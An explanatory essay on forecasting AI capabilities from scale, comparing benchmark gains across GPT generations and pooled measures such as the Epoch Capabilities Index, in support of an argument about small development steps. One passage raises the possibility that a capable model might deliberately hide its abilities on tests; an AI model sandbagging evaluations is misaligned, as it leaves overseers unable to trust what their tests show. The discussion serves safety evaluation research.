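For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight versions of the model, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All eight trained on 300 billion tokens, so compute rose roughly in proportion to size, about 1,400-fold from the smallest to the largest. Loss stayed close to the power law for two orders of magnitude beyond the earlier experiments. Scores on most tasks also rose fairly smoothly, and they rose faster when the prompt included worked examples.

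However, the models in the series are unevenly spaced. Each of the first six steps multiplied the model's size by between 1.7 and 2.8, while the last multiplied it by 13, so any changes between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters appear as a single change.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that the company made from much smaller models trained with similar methods. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, staff fitted a power law with a floor to models that used up to 10,000 times less compute, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code. Before training finished, they also registered a prediction of how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval, using models with up to 1,000 times less compute. This forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest of six difficulty groups and almost as good for most of the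 others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The second forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which researchers cannot estimate for a problem that a small model never solves. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of tries. This meant the method could forecast improvement on problems that small models sometimes solved, but not the first appearance of an ability.

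OpenAI also reported a trend that reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4, which did much better.

The loss forecast spanned a 10,000-fold gap in compute, far wider than any step between GPT generations, including the roughly seventyfold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Developers therefore do not need small steps to predict a larger model's loss.

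### Abrupt gains on single tasks

Specific abilities are less regular. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from Anthropic, set the smooth fall in loss beside three abrupt gains on particular tasks:

| Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs (Google models) | 6% correct at 68 billion parameters | 13% at 138 billion |
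| Adding three-digit numbers (GPT-3) | Under 1% below 6 billion; 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU (Gopher) | Under 30% below 6 billion | 60% at 280 billion |

Random guessing on MMLU scores 25 per cent, so the smaller Gopher models did little better than chance. The programming score hardly changed as models grew a hundredfold, then more than doubled when size roughly doubled. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text changes smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a particular day. They warned that harmful abilities could appear just as abruptly and be hard to anticipate from smaller models.

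Of the three examples, the programming result is the strongest evidence against small steps because it happened within one doubling of size, though the gain was only 7 percentage points. The addition and MMLU gains each span a more than tenfold increase in size, and models of intermediate size might have shown gradual improvement.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the phenomenon its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that researchers can't predict it by simply extrapolating from the smaller models. Whether researchers can predict an ability depends on what they measure in the smaller models.

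### How much of a jump comes from the metric

Rylan Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a model must get all four digits of a sum's answer right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises evenly from 30 to 50, 70 and 90 per cent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 1 to 6, 24 and 66 per cent. A test with few questions exaggerates the effect, because a model that succeeds once in 200 tries will probably score zero on 50 questions.

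The reply weakens the claim that nobody could have predicted such jumps. A developer who tracked the accuracy of each digit would have had warning of the jump on addition problems. OpenAI relied on a similar idea when it used the logarithm of the pass rate in its GPT-4 forecast. But the jumps can still matter, because a computer program that is nearly right often does not run, and someone worried about an AI system writing working attack code cares when the whole program succeeds.

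A better metric does not always restore predictability either. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, among everything it could have written, had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. This share fell to about 40 per cent when the probability was measured among the listed options only, as in a multiple-choice test. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

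Predicting how multiple-choice scores change as models grow is hard because it requires predicting the probability a model will give each wrong option, as well as the correct one. A small model might give the correct option a probability of 2 per cent and the most likely wrong option 1 per cent, and so answer correctly. A larger model might give them 4 and 5 per cent, and so answer incorrectly despite doubling the probability of the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues found that switching to the Brier score, a continuous measure, did not solve this problem. Their models were small, with at most about 13 billion parameters, and they tested only multiple-choice questions.

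Some jumps also persist when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, lists cases in which smoother metrics remove part of a jump, but training runs that differ only in their random starting point still split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The dispute has therefore narrowed. Better measurement would have predicted many of the famous jumps, but only if someone had known beforehand which ability to measure.

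### Points gained per tenfold compute

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), an Epoch AI analysis, compares released models on two difficult tests to estimate the average gain in scores from more compute. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MATH Level 5 is the hardest tier of a set of competition mathematics problems. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, and some did worse because they misread the format. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. On MATH Level 5 the gain was about 17 points, but scores varied much more around the trend.

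At those rates, doubling compute adds about 4 points on GPQA Diamond and 5 on MATH Level 5, and tripling it adds about 6 and 8. These gains look modest compared with the large differences users noticed between models whose compute differed by no more than a factor of three. But the rates come from comparing models from different companies and years, so they don't isolate the effect of compute. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than older ones that used the same compute, which shows that methods improved too. If newer models also tended to use more compute, the 12 and 17 points include some of the gains from better methods. Denain left out many of the best performers, including OpenAI's o1, because he had no compute estimates for them.

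Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how high a model can score on a given compute budget after good post-training. They used about 7,000 versions of mostly open models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a boundary that only the top 2 per cent of models at each level of pretraining compute should exceed. The boundaries were S-shaped, with scores rising slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary was 42 per cent on GPQA, 54 per cent on MATH Level 5 and 83 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

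To test whether compute remains a reliable guide, the researchers fitted each boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models that stayed under the boundary was within 2 percentage points of what the older fit implied. The main exception was MATH Level 5, where newer models kept exceeding the boundary. These checks covered periods of about three months between 2024 and early 2025, but a later batch of models running to March 2026 gave similar results. Because the curves are S-shaped, the same increase in compute can add almost nothing near the bottom or top of a test's score range and a great deal in the middle, so no single figure for points gained per tenfold increase in compute holds for long.

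### What follows for small steps

Training models at small steps in compute does little to improve forecasts of loss, which already hold across four orders of magnitude, but it can reveal specific abilities while they are still weak. If each model uses a third of the compute of the next, all the smaller models together use about half as much as the largest. Three intermediate models would have divided the seventyfold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 into steps of about threefold. The time needed to examine each model before training the next is a greater drawback than the extra compute.

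The ladder does not guarantee a warning. The programming score that doubled between 68 and 138 billion parameters would have jumped within a single threefold step, and a developer that stopped testing just below such a jump could miss it. Testers also have to think of the right test. Ganguli and colleagues note that people may not learn of an ability until someone happens to give the model an input that reveals it. They describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that they could steer it to any subject, although its makers had adapted the model only for role-playing.

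These experiments measure what models can do on tests they have no reason to fail deliberately, not whether a model would use an ability against its developer's wishes. The argument over small steps depends partly on whether a capable model might hide its abilities, and a smooth curve of test scores is not evidence for or against that.

### What post-training adds

The experiments from 2020 to 2022 that isolated the effect of scale trained models only to predict text, with no post-training. When GPT-4 came out, this omission was fairly small for tests of knowledge. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. The heavy use of reinforcement learning since late 2024 has made the omission much larger, and Zhang and colleagues show where it has grown.

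Models that had only been pretrained scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that mostly tests knowledge, but far below them on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. The gap in mathematics widened as methods improved. In a statistical fit based on model size and release date, the best achievable score on MATH Level 5 for a model fixed at 13 billion parameters rose from 3 per cent for the earliest models in the data to 94 per cent for the latest. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. These are fitted values, and models of the same size can differ in how much text they trained on, so the increases do not measure the effect of post-training alone.

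Pretraining compute still matters for post-trained models. Zhang and colleagues found that raw pretrained models often scored worse than others that had used less compute, while the best post-trained scores rose steadily with compute. Among the newest open models, the best mathematics scores improved mainly at high levels of compute. This suggests that post-training can improve a larger base model more, so a developer can increase pretraining compute modestly, see little change in the raw model, and still get a large gain in ability from post-training it months later.

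A safety rule that requires new tests only when pretraining compute grows would miss that second step. The method in *Prescriptive Scaling* would detect a new training recipe only after newer models began to exceed the boundary set by older ones.

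## Benchmark scores before and after each generation

Test scores from two generations give a rough idea of how far apart the models were, but they cannot show what caused the improvement. That distance matters to a developer deciding whether its experience with the old model still applies to the new one. The measured gap depends heavily on which tests people choose and which version of the older model they compare against.

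### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Researchers have abandoned most of the tests that OpenAI used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Brown and colleagues reported that perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3. On Natural Questions, a set of queries that people had typed into Google, OpenAI reported that GPT-2 answered about 4 per cent correctly and GPT-3 about 15 per cent, or 30 per cent when the prompt included worked examples.

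By the time GPT-4 arrived in March 2023, developers were mostly quoting MMLU and HumanEval. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the MMLU score rose from 44 to 86 per cent, and the share of HumanEval programming problems solved rose from 0 to 67 per cent. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a 2025 Obsolete article about the reception of GPT-5, includes all four figures. MMLU's creators tested GPT-3 on MMLU, and OpenAI ran the other three tests itself.

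GPT-4's exam results drew more public attention. OpenAI reported that the model scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, and estimated that this was around the 90th percentile of test-takers. GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th percentile. OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 specifically for exams, but its training data included a minority of the questions, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores.

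In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, an independent study by Bommarito and Katz, found that GPT-3.5 answered 50.3 per cent of the exam's multiple-choice questions correctly with the best prompt they tried. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The model reached a passing rate in two subjects, evidence and torts. Bommarito and Katz predicted that a language model would soon pass the multiple-choice part, and GPT-4 did so three months later.

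*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports that a 2023 reanalysis by Eric Martínez ranked GPT-4 around the 68th percentile of people who sat the bar exam in July and below the median of qualified attorneys. On the written parts, it ranked around the 15th percentile of attorneys. These rankings were lower than OpenAI's estimate mainly because the comparison group was different, so the apparent jump of 80 percentiles from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is a poor measure of a step between models. The exam score itself rose by 85 points out of 400.

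### Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5

After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. For each step, it looked for tests that were widely cited at the time, especially those on which the earlier model struggled, and subtracted the earlier model's score from the later one's. Epoch AI called this approach naive and said it was meant to capture perceived progress. It found dramatic improvements in both steps.

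Epoch AI used harder tests for the step to GPT-5 than for the previous step because models were already scoring close to the maximum on the older ones. Before GPT-5 appeared, OpenAI's o3 had scored 93 per cent on MMLU and o4-mini had scored 99 per cent on HumanEval. The harder tests included GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which makes a correct guess very unlikely.

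Epoch AI could not find scores for the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 on those three tests, so it used the earliest version available for each. For GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, this was a minor update from June 2023. For the mock AIME, it was GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, a more substantial update.

This makes the result a loose lower bound on the gain from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5. The full gain was probably larger, because the result leaves out any improvement OpenAI made between March 2023 and the later version. The bound holds only if the updates did not make the model worse at these tests, which seems safe to assume for GPT-4 Turbo and slightly less safe for the June 2023 update. It is loosest for the mock AIME, where the starting model came out 13 months after GPT-4 and only 16 months before GPT-5.

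In Epoch AI's own runs, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 21 per cent on MATH Level 5. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page, GPT-5 scored 86 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 91 per cent on the mock AIME. It scored about 98 per cent on MATH Level 5.

A model's score also depends on how the test is set up. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software projects, Obsolete contrasts 2.8 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo with 65 per cent for GPT-5. But the 2.8 per cent came from a simple setup in which the model was given some files and asked for a fix. The benchmark's leaderboard lists the same model at about 22 per cent when it worked as an agent that could search and edit the code. GPT-5's score also varies, as Epoch AI gives 74 per cent and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* gives 74.9 per cent on a fixed subset of 477 of the 500 tasks.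 If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score would have been 71 per cent.

### What a percentage point is worth

Epoch AI measured progress in percentage points, which it acknowledged is an imperfect unit. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent is arguably harder and more significant than a rise from 50 to 55.

Log-odds are a common way to compare gains that start from different scores. If a model answers a fraction *p* of questions correctly, its log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Going from 50 to 55 per cent raises the log-odds by 0.20, while going from 90 to 95 per cent raises them by 0.75, nearly four times as much. The first rise removes a tenth of the model's errors and the second removes half.

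The table applies both units to the two generation steps. It uses o3 in place of GPT-5 for MMLU.

| Step | Test | Scores (%) | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | MMLU | 44 to 86 | 42 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | HumanEval | 0 to 67 | 67 | No finite value |
| GPT-4 to o3 | MMLU | 86 to 93 | 7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | HumanEval | 67 to 93 | 26 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) to GPT-5 | GPQA Diamond | 33 to 86 | 53 | 2.5 |
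| GPT-4 (June 2023) to GPT-5 | MATH Level 5 | 21 to 98 | 77 | 5.2 |

On MMLU, the first step was six times as large as the second in points but less than three times as large in log-odds. Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 100 per cent, and near either end a small change in score changes them a lot. If GPT-5 had scored 97 instead of 98 per cent on MATH Level 5, the gain in log-odds would drop from 5.2 to 4.8. Gains on different tests are also hard to compare, because if all the questions in a test are about equally difficult, a small improvement in ability can take a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

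### Saturation and the choice of tests

A test saturates when the best models score too high for it to separate them. GPQA Diamond saturated in about three years. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates score 65 per cent on the test's 198 questions, and skilled non-experts score 34 per cent even with web access. GPT-4 scored at the non-expert level in June 2023. By September 2026 the best models from the top two developers scored 96.3 and 95.3 per cent, a difference of two questions. The evaluation company Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models, and the top three models on the final list in its *GPQA Diamond* are within a point of one another.

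MATH Level 5 followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* explains that these 1,324 questions were chosen from the larger MATH collection because the best models had not yet saturated them. GPT-5 has since done so. The practical ceiling is often below 100 per cent because large tests usually contain some questions with wrong official answers.

Benchmark saturation can lead people to disagree about the same models. Alex Wilkins wrote in *New Scientist* that on many benchmarks GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which ones, he named MMLU and HumanEval, but noted that models so far apart in time are hard to compare. He was right about both tests, and on MMLU the gain was smaller even in log-odds. But GPT-4 already scored 86 per cent on MMLU, so GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's 42-point gain over GPT-3.

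Switching to tests that the older model failed introduces the opposite bias, because those tests leave the most room for improvement. Such a comparison would exclude any test on which GPT-4 had already scored 95 per cent. Popularity adds to the bias, since people tend to keep citing tests on which models are improving, and developers tend to train for the tests that people cite. A test that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both failed might never have become well known.

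Epoch AI applied the same rule to both steps, so the bias probably inflates both. This affects the estimated size of each step more than the comparison between them. The two steps appear to have been broadly similar in size, but the evidence is not enough to rank them. METR's time horizons, which depend less on the choice of a single test, also suggest similar sizes, growing 36-fold in the first step and 25-fold in the second.

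### How OpenAI spread the gain across releases

Even if the two steps were equally large, users got the second one gradually, over several releases. The table splits GPT-5's gain on GPQA Diamond across the models OpenAI released along the way. Epoch AI did not publish runs of every model together, so two of the scores come from *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public table of its own test results.

| Model | Release | Score (%) | Run by | Gain in points |
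|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (updated) | June 2023 | 33 | Epoch AI | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 43 | Epoch AI | 10 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 49 | Epoch AI | 6 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 70 | Epoch AI | 21 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 76 | OpenAI | 6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 83 | OpenAI | 7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 86 | Epoch AI | 3 |

Releases before GPT-5 account for 50 of the 53 points. In log-odds, GPT-5's share is a little larger, at about 9 per cent. Mixing two evaluators adds some error. Epoch AI found that developers' own GPQA scores mostly agree with its runs. OpenAI's and Epoch's scores are within a point of each other for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but OpenAI's is three points higher for o1-preview. If OpenAI's o3 score is also three points too high, GPT-5 added about six points instead of three.

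MATH Level 5 scores follow a similar but less extreme pattern. Epoch AI measured GPT-4 Turbo at 36 per cent, GPT-4o at 48 and o1-preview at 68. The smaller o1-mini, released the same day as o1-preview, reached 81 per cent, so OpenAI had made 60 points of the 77-point gain up to GPT-5 eleven months before releasing that model.

The biggest single gain on GPQA Diamond came with o1-preview, four months after GPT-4o. The extra training behind the o-series was probably small, so training compute would have increased very little between the two models. The rise in scores was slightly more gradual when other companies' models are included, since two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56 and 58 per cent in June and October 2024.

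### Why GPT-5 seemed a small step

Many people had expected GPT-5 in 2024, about a year after GPT-4, according to the launch-day article *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 first, and by August 2025 regular users were comparing GPT-5 with o3. On the 2025 AIME, o3 scored 88.9 per cent and GPT-5 94.6, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so the difference averaged fewer than two questions.

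Rival companies had also caught up. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5 scored 86 per cent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 87 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples, GPT-5 scored 10 per cent and Grok 4 scored 16. Wildeford wrote in *GPT-5* that the model's result on FrontierMath, a research-level mathematics test, was an advance in line with the existing trend. He also called the release a giant leap for normal people, presumably because many ChatGPT users had never chosen a reasoning model before.

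GPT-5 included a router that chose which model should answer each question. The router failed on release, and OpenAI had to restore older models that it had removed from ChatGPT without notice. Some improvements, such as lower prices, did not show up in ability scores. By Obsolete's figures, a million tokens cost $3.44 on GPT-5, compared with $37.50 on GPT-4.

Obsolete argues that OpenAI could have called o3 GPT-5 when it announced the model in December 2024, and that the name would have seemed more deserved. GPQA results support this, since o3 scored 34 points higher than GPT-4o, while the actual GPT-5 scored a few points higher than o3.

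Obsolete also questions the strategy of releasing each improvement as it comes, which is meant to give society time to react. It argues that the strategy may be fundamentally flawed because the public and the media now dismiss each increment. As evidence it cites David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who wrote two days after GPT-5 launched that "Doomer narratives were wrong", though he might have reached the same view without it. Such dismissal is a serious problem for anyone who relies on public alarm to slow development. It matters less for a developer's own testing, since staff who compare every model with those from two years earlier can still see the full improvement.

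### The dispute over GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, having used perhaps ten times as much compute on it as on GPT-4. The company's *Introducing GPT-4.5* presented it as a step forward in scaling pretraining, with broader knowledge and a better grasp of what users wanted, but without reasoning. Many people found it disappointing. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* described the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as going from okay to good, and the move from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 as going from great to really great. It said the effect of this round of scaling was less obvious than expected.

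OpenAI's published scores for GPT-4.5 are mixed. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it scored 62.5 per cent, well above GPT-4o's best of 40 and o3's 49. On GPQA it scored 69.5 per cent, compared with at most 53 for any version of GPT-4o, but less than o1. On HumanEval it scored slightly below GPT-4o, though scores on that test were already near the maximum.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about scaling, argued in an online discussion that the tenfold step to GPT-4.5 brought less improvement than earlier ones. He said GPT-4 improved so much on GPT-3.5 that people needed entirely new benchmarks to measure it, while GPT-4.5 seemed to him to climb about half of one benchmark. He accepted that this evidence is subjective and open to dispute.

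He did not claim that the scaling laws had failed, because they predict loss, and loss can keep falling while useful ability stalls. In his example, a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes would keep getting better at predicting nursery rhymes. GPT-4's training text probably already included most of the books ever written, so adding more online comments might do little. He also noted that post-training had greatly improved GPT-4 after its release. If OpenAI had post-trained GPT-4.5 in the same way, he argued, the extra compute had added little, and if it had not, its neglect of its most expensive model needed explaining.

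One reply was that OpenAI could have abandoned GPT-4.5 even if pretraining was working as well as ever, because reinforcement learning on smaller models was producing large gains cheaply. A second was that people in 2025 were comparing GPT-4.5 with models that may have taken several times the original GPT-4's compute, so the increase in compute over those models was closer to threefold than tenfold. A third was that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench. That ratio probably depends on GPT-4's 2.8 per cent score from the simple setup, since ten times its 22 per cent score would exceed 100 per cent.

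tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, proposed a more systematic test, which is to predict GPT-4.5's scores from its compute and see whether it fell short. One version of this allows for algorithms becoming four times as efficient each year. Over the two years after GPT-4 that gives a factor of 16, and a tenfold increase in raw compute brings the total to 160, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. At Denain's average rate of 12 points per order of magnitude on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.5 should have scored about 26 points more than GPT-4's 33 per cent, or 59. It scored 69.5.

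By this rough calculation, GPT-4.5 was not below trend. But the calculation cannot separate the effect of extra compute from that of better methods, and Ord's claim concerns only compute. GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model that OpenAI released two months later, scored 66.3 per cent on GPQA, which suggests that compute was not the main source of the gain. An interview quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* also supports Ord's explanation. In it, a member of the GPT-4.5 team said that compute had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 onwards data limited some aspects of the work more. Together, this evidence makes it likely that a tenfold increase in pretraining raised scores on reasoning tests less than it once had, while still adding a lot of factual knowledge.

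### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra came 13 months after GPT-5, less than half the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Artificial Analysis measured its GPQA Diamond score at 96.3 per cent, about 10 points above GPT-5's 86 per cent. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already scored 95.2 per cent in Vals AI's runs, so Astra added about one point to a saturated test. The final step was also modest on independent indices that combine many tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra 6 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol and the same score as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

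The change was much larger on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest section of that test. GPT-5 scored 22 per cent on the revised version, and OpenAI reports 98 per cent for Astra. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved only 6 of the 48 original problems in one run and 8 across two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions. Scores on the 20 problems that Epoch AI held back are therefore better evidence, though OpenAI's access does not show that it trained on the other 28.

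OpenAI also reported 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games. Its choice of headline tests repeats the selection problem from GPT-5. Models had recently done badly on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, so these tests highlight a large gain. In software engineering, where Anthropic was strong, Astra still trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the combined measure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Astra's score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 also leaves almost no room to measure the next model's improvement on that test.

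## Pooled measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons

Two research organisations have built measures that stay useful for longer than any single benchmark. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one score. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Each measure puts GPT-4 and much later models on one scale, so it can show how large the step is between any two of them.

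### How Epoch AI fits the index

The method resembles item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from the same answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI models. They give each model *m* one ability C, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is

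score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope α is how quickly scores rise with ability, and it is low for a test that mixes very easy and very hard questions. Under this formula, a model's log-odds on a benchmark equal α(C − D), so on any one test, equal gains in ability add equal amounts to the log-odds.

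Ho and colleagues started with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then used a computer to adjust them all until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit can link two models that have no benchmark in common if each shares one with a third model.

The scale is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving one commonsense test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, Epoch AI rescales the results for the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the original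 scale is about 24 index points.

By mid-2026 the index covered 168 models and more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores before it rates a model.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.7 on the index, 28.3 points below GPT-5. Their scores on GPQA Diamond differ by 2.5 in log-odds, or about 0.09 per index point. At that rate, a six-point step on the index would raise a GPQA Diamond score of 50 per cent to about 63 per cent.

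A single number hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken. Epoch AI also publishes scores by field. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks, which Ho and colleagues thought probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. They fitted average scores on whole benchmarks because few developers publish answers to individual questions. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. The fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, since few models have yet done well on them.

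### Every step at the frontier since GPT-4

Epoch AI published a table of index scores in mid-2026 to show how long each model had held the top position. Each step below is a leader's score minus the previous leader's. Where two record-setting models came out on the same day, the row gives the higher score.

| Leading model | Reached the top | ECI | Step | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – | 352 |
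| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.9 | 1.0 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 0.7 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 | 84 |
| o1-mini (with o1-preview) | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 96 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.2 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.9 | 2.2 | 22 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.2 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 | 61 |
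| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.5 | 0.5 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.4 | 2.9 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.7 | 1.3 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (with Claude Opus 4.6) | February 2026 | 155.9 | 1.1 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.9 | 2.1 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 3.4 | – |

OpenAI's o3-pro also led for 58 days between o3 and GPT-5, so the 2.9 points between those two models came in two smaller steps.

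The two largest steps came from OpenAI's first reasoning models. If each model is counted separately, o1-preview gained 5.9 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 gained 6.2 over o1-mini. No other model gained as much as 3 points over the one before it. The 3.4-point step in April 2026 combines gains of 0.7 from GPT-5.5 and 2.7 from GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released together.

Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the lead after GPT-4. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for a hundred days. The lead passed between companies eight times, not counting the day in February 2026 when Anthropic and OpenAI both released a record-setting model.

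Some of these changes are smaller than the index can reliably measure. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and in every row, including the two largest steps, the new leader's uncertainty range overlaps that of the model it replaced. But the ranges for GPT-4 (121 to 133) and GPT-5 (147 to 156) are far apart.

Refitting the index can also change which model leads. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in a fit with data up to December 2025, but GPT-5.2 is 0.3 points ahead in the 2026 table. The June 2023 update of GPT-4 scores 4.1 points below the March original. Either OpenAI made the model worse or the index can be wrong by about 4 points for a single model, which is more than most steps in the table.

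### Small steps and large leaps from one table

GPT-5 scored 24.2 points above GPT-4, about four times the largest gain by any single model over the previous leader. The gap accumulated over a series of releases, with a new model taking the lead every couple of months, typically by about two points.

The gain was uneven, however. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to o1 in December, the frontier rose 12.7 points in 180 days, which is just over half the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in about a fifth of the time.

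For the safety argument, the relevant size of a step depends on how long people need to study a model. The steps are small, but they arrive every seven weeks, which leaves little time to learn from each one. After o1, the frontier rose about 14 points a year. If a developer needed six months to understand a new model, the frontier would rise about 7 points in that time, more than the step in any row of the table.

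The table also pools all developers, so a company that starts behind the leader can make a large step of its own but barely raise the record.

| Model | Step over the best earlier model from any company | Step over the same company's earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 1.0 | 7.5 (Claude 2) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | None; 0.9 below o1 | 7.5 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024) |
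| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 2.2 | 9.3 (Gemini 2.0 Pro) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 2.9 | 7.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 0.8 | 5.9 (Claude Opus 4.5) |

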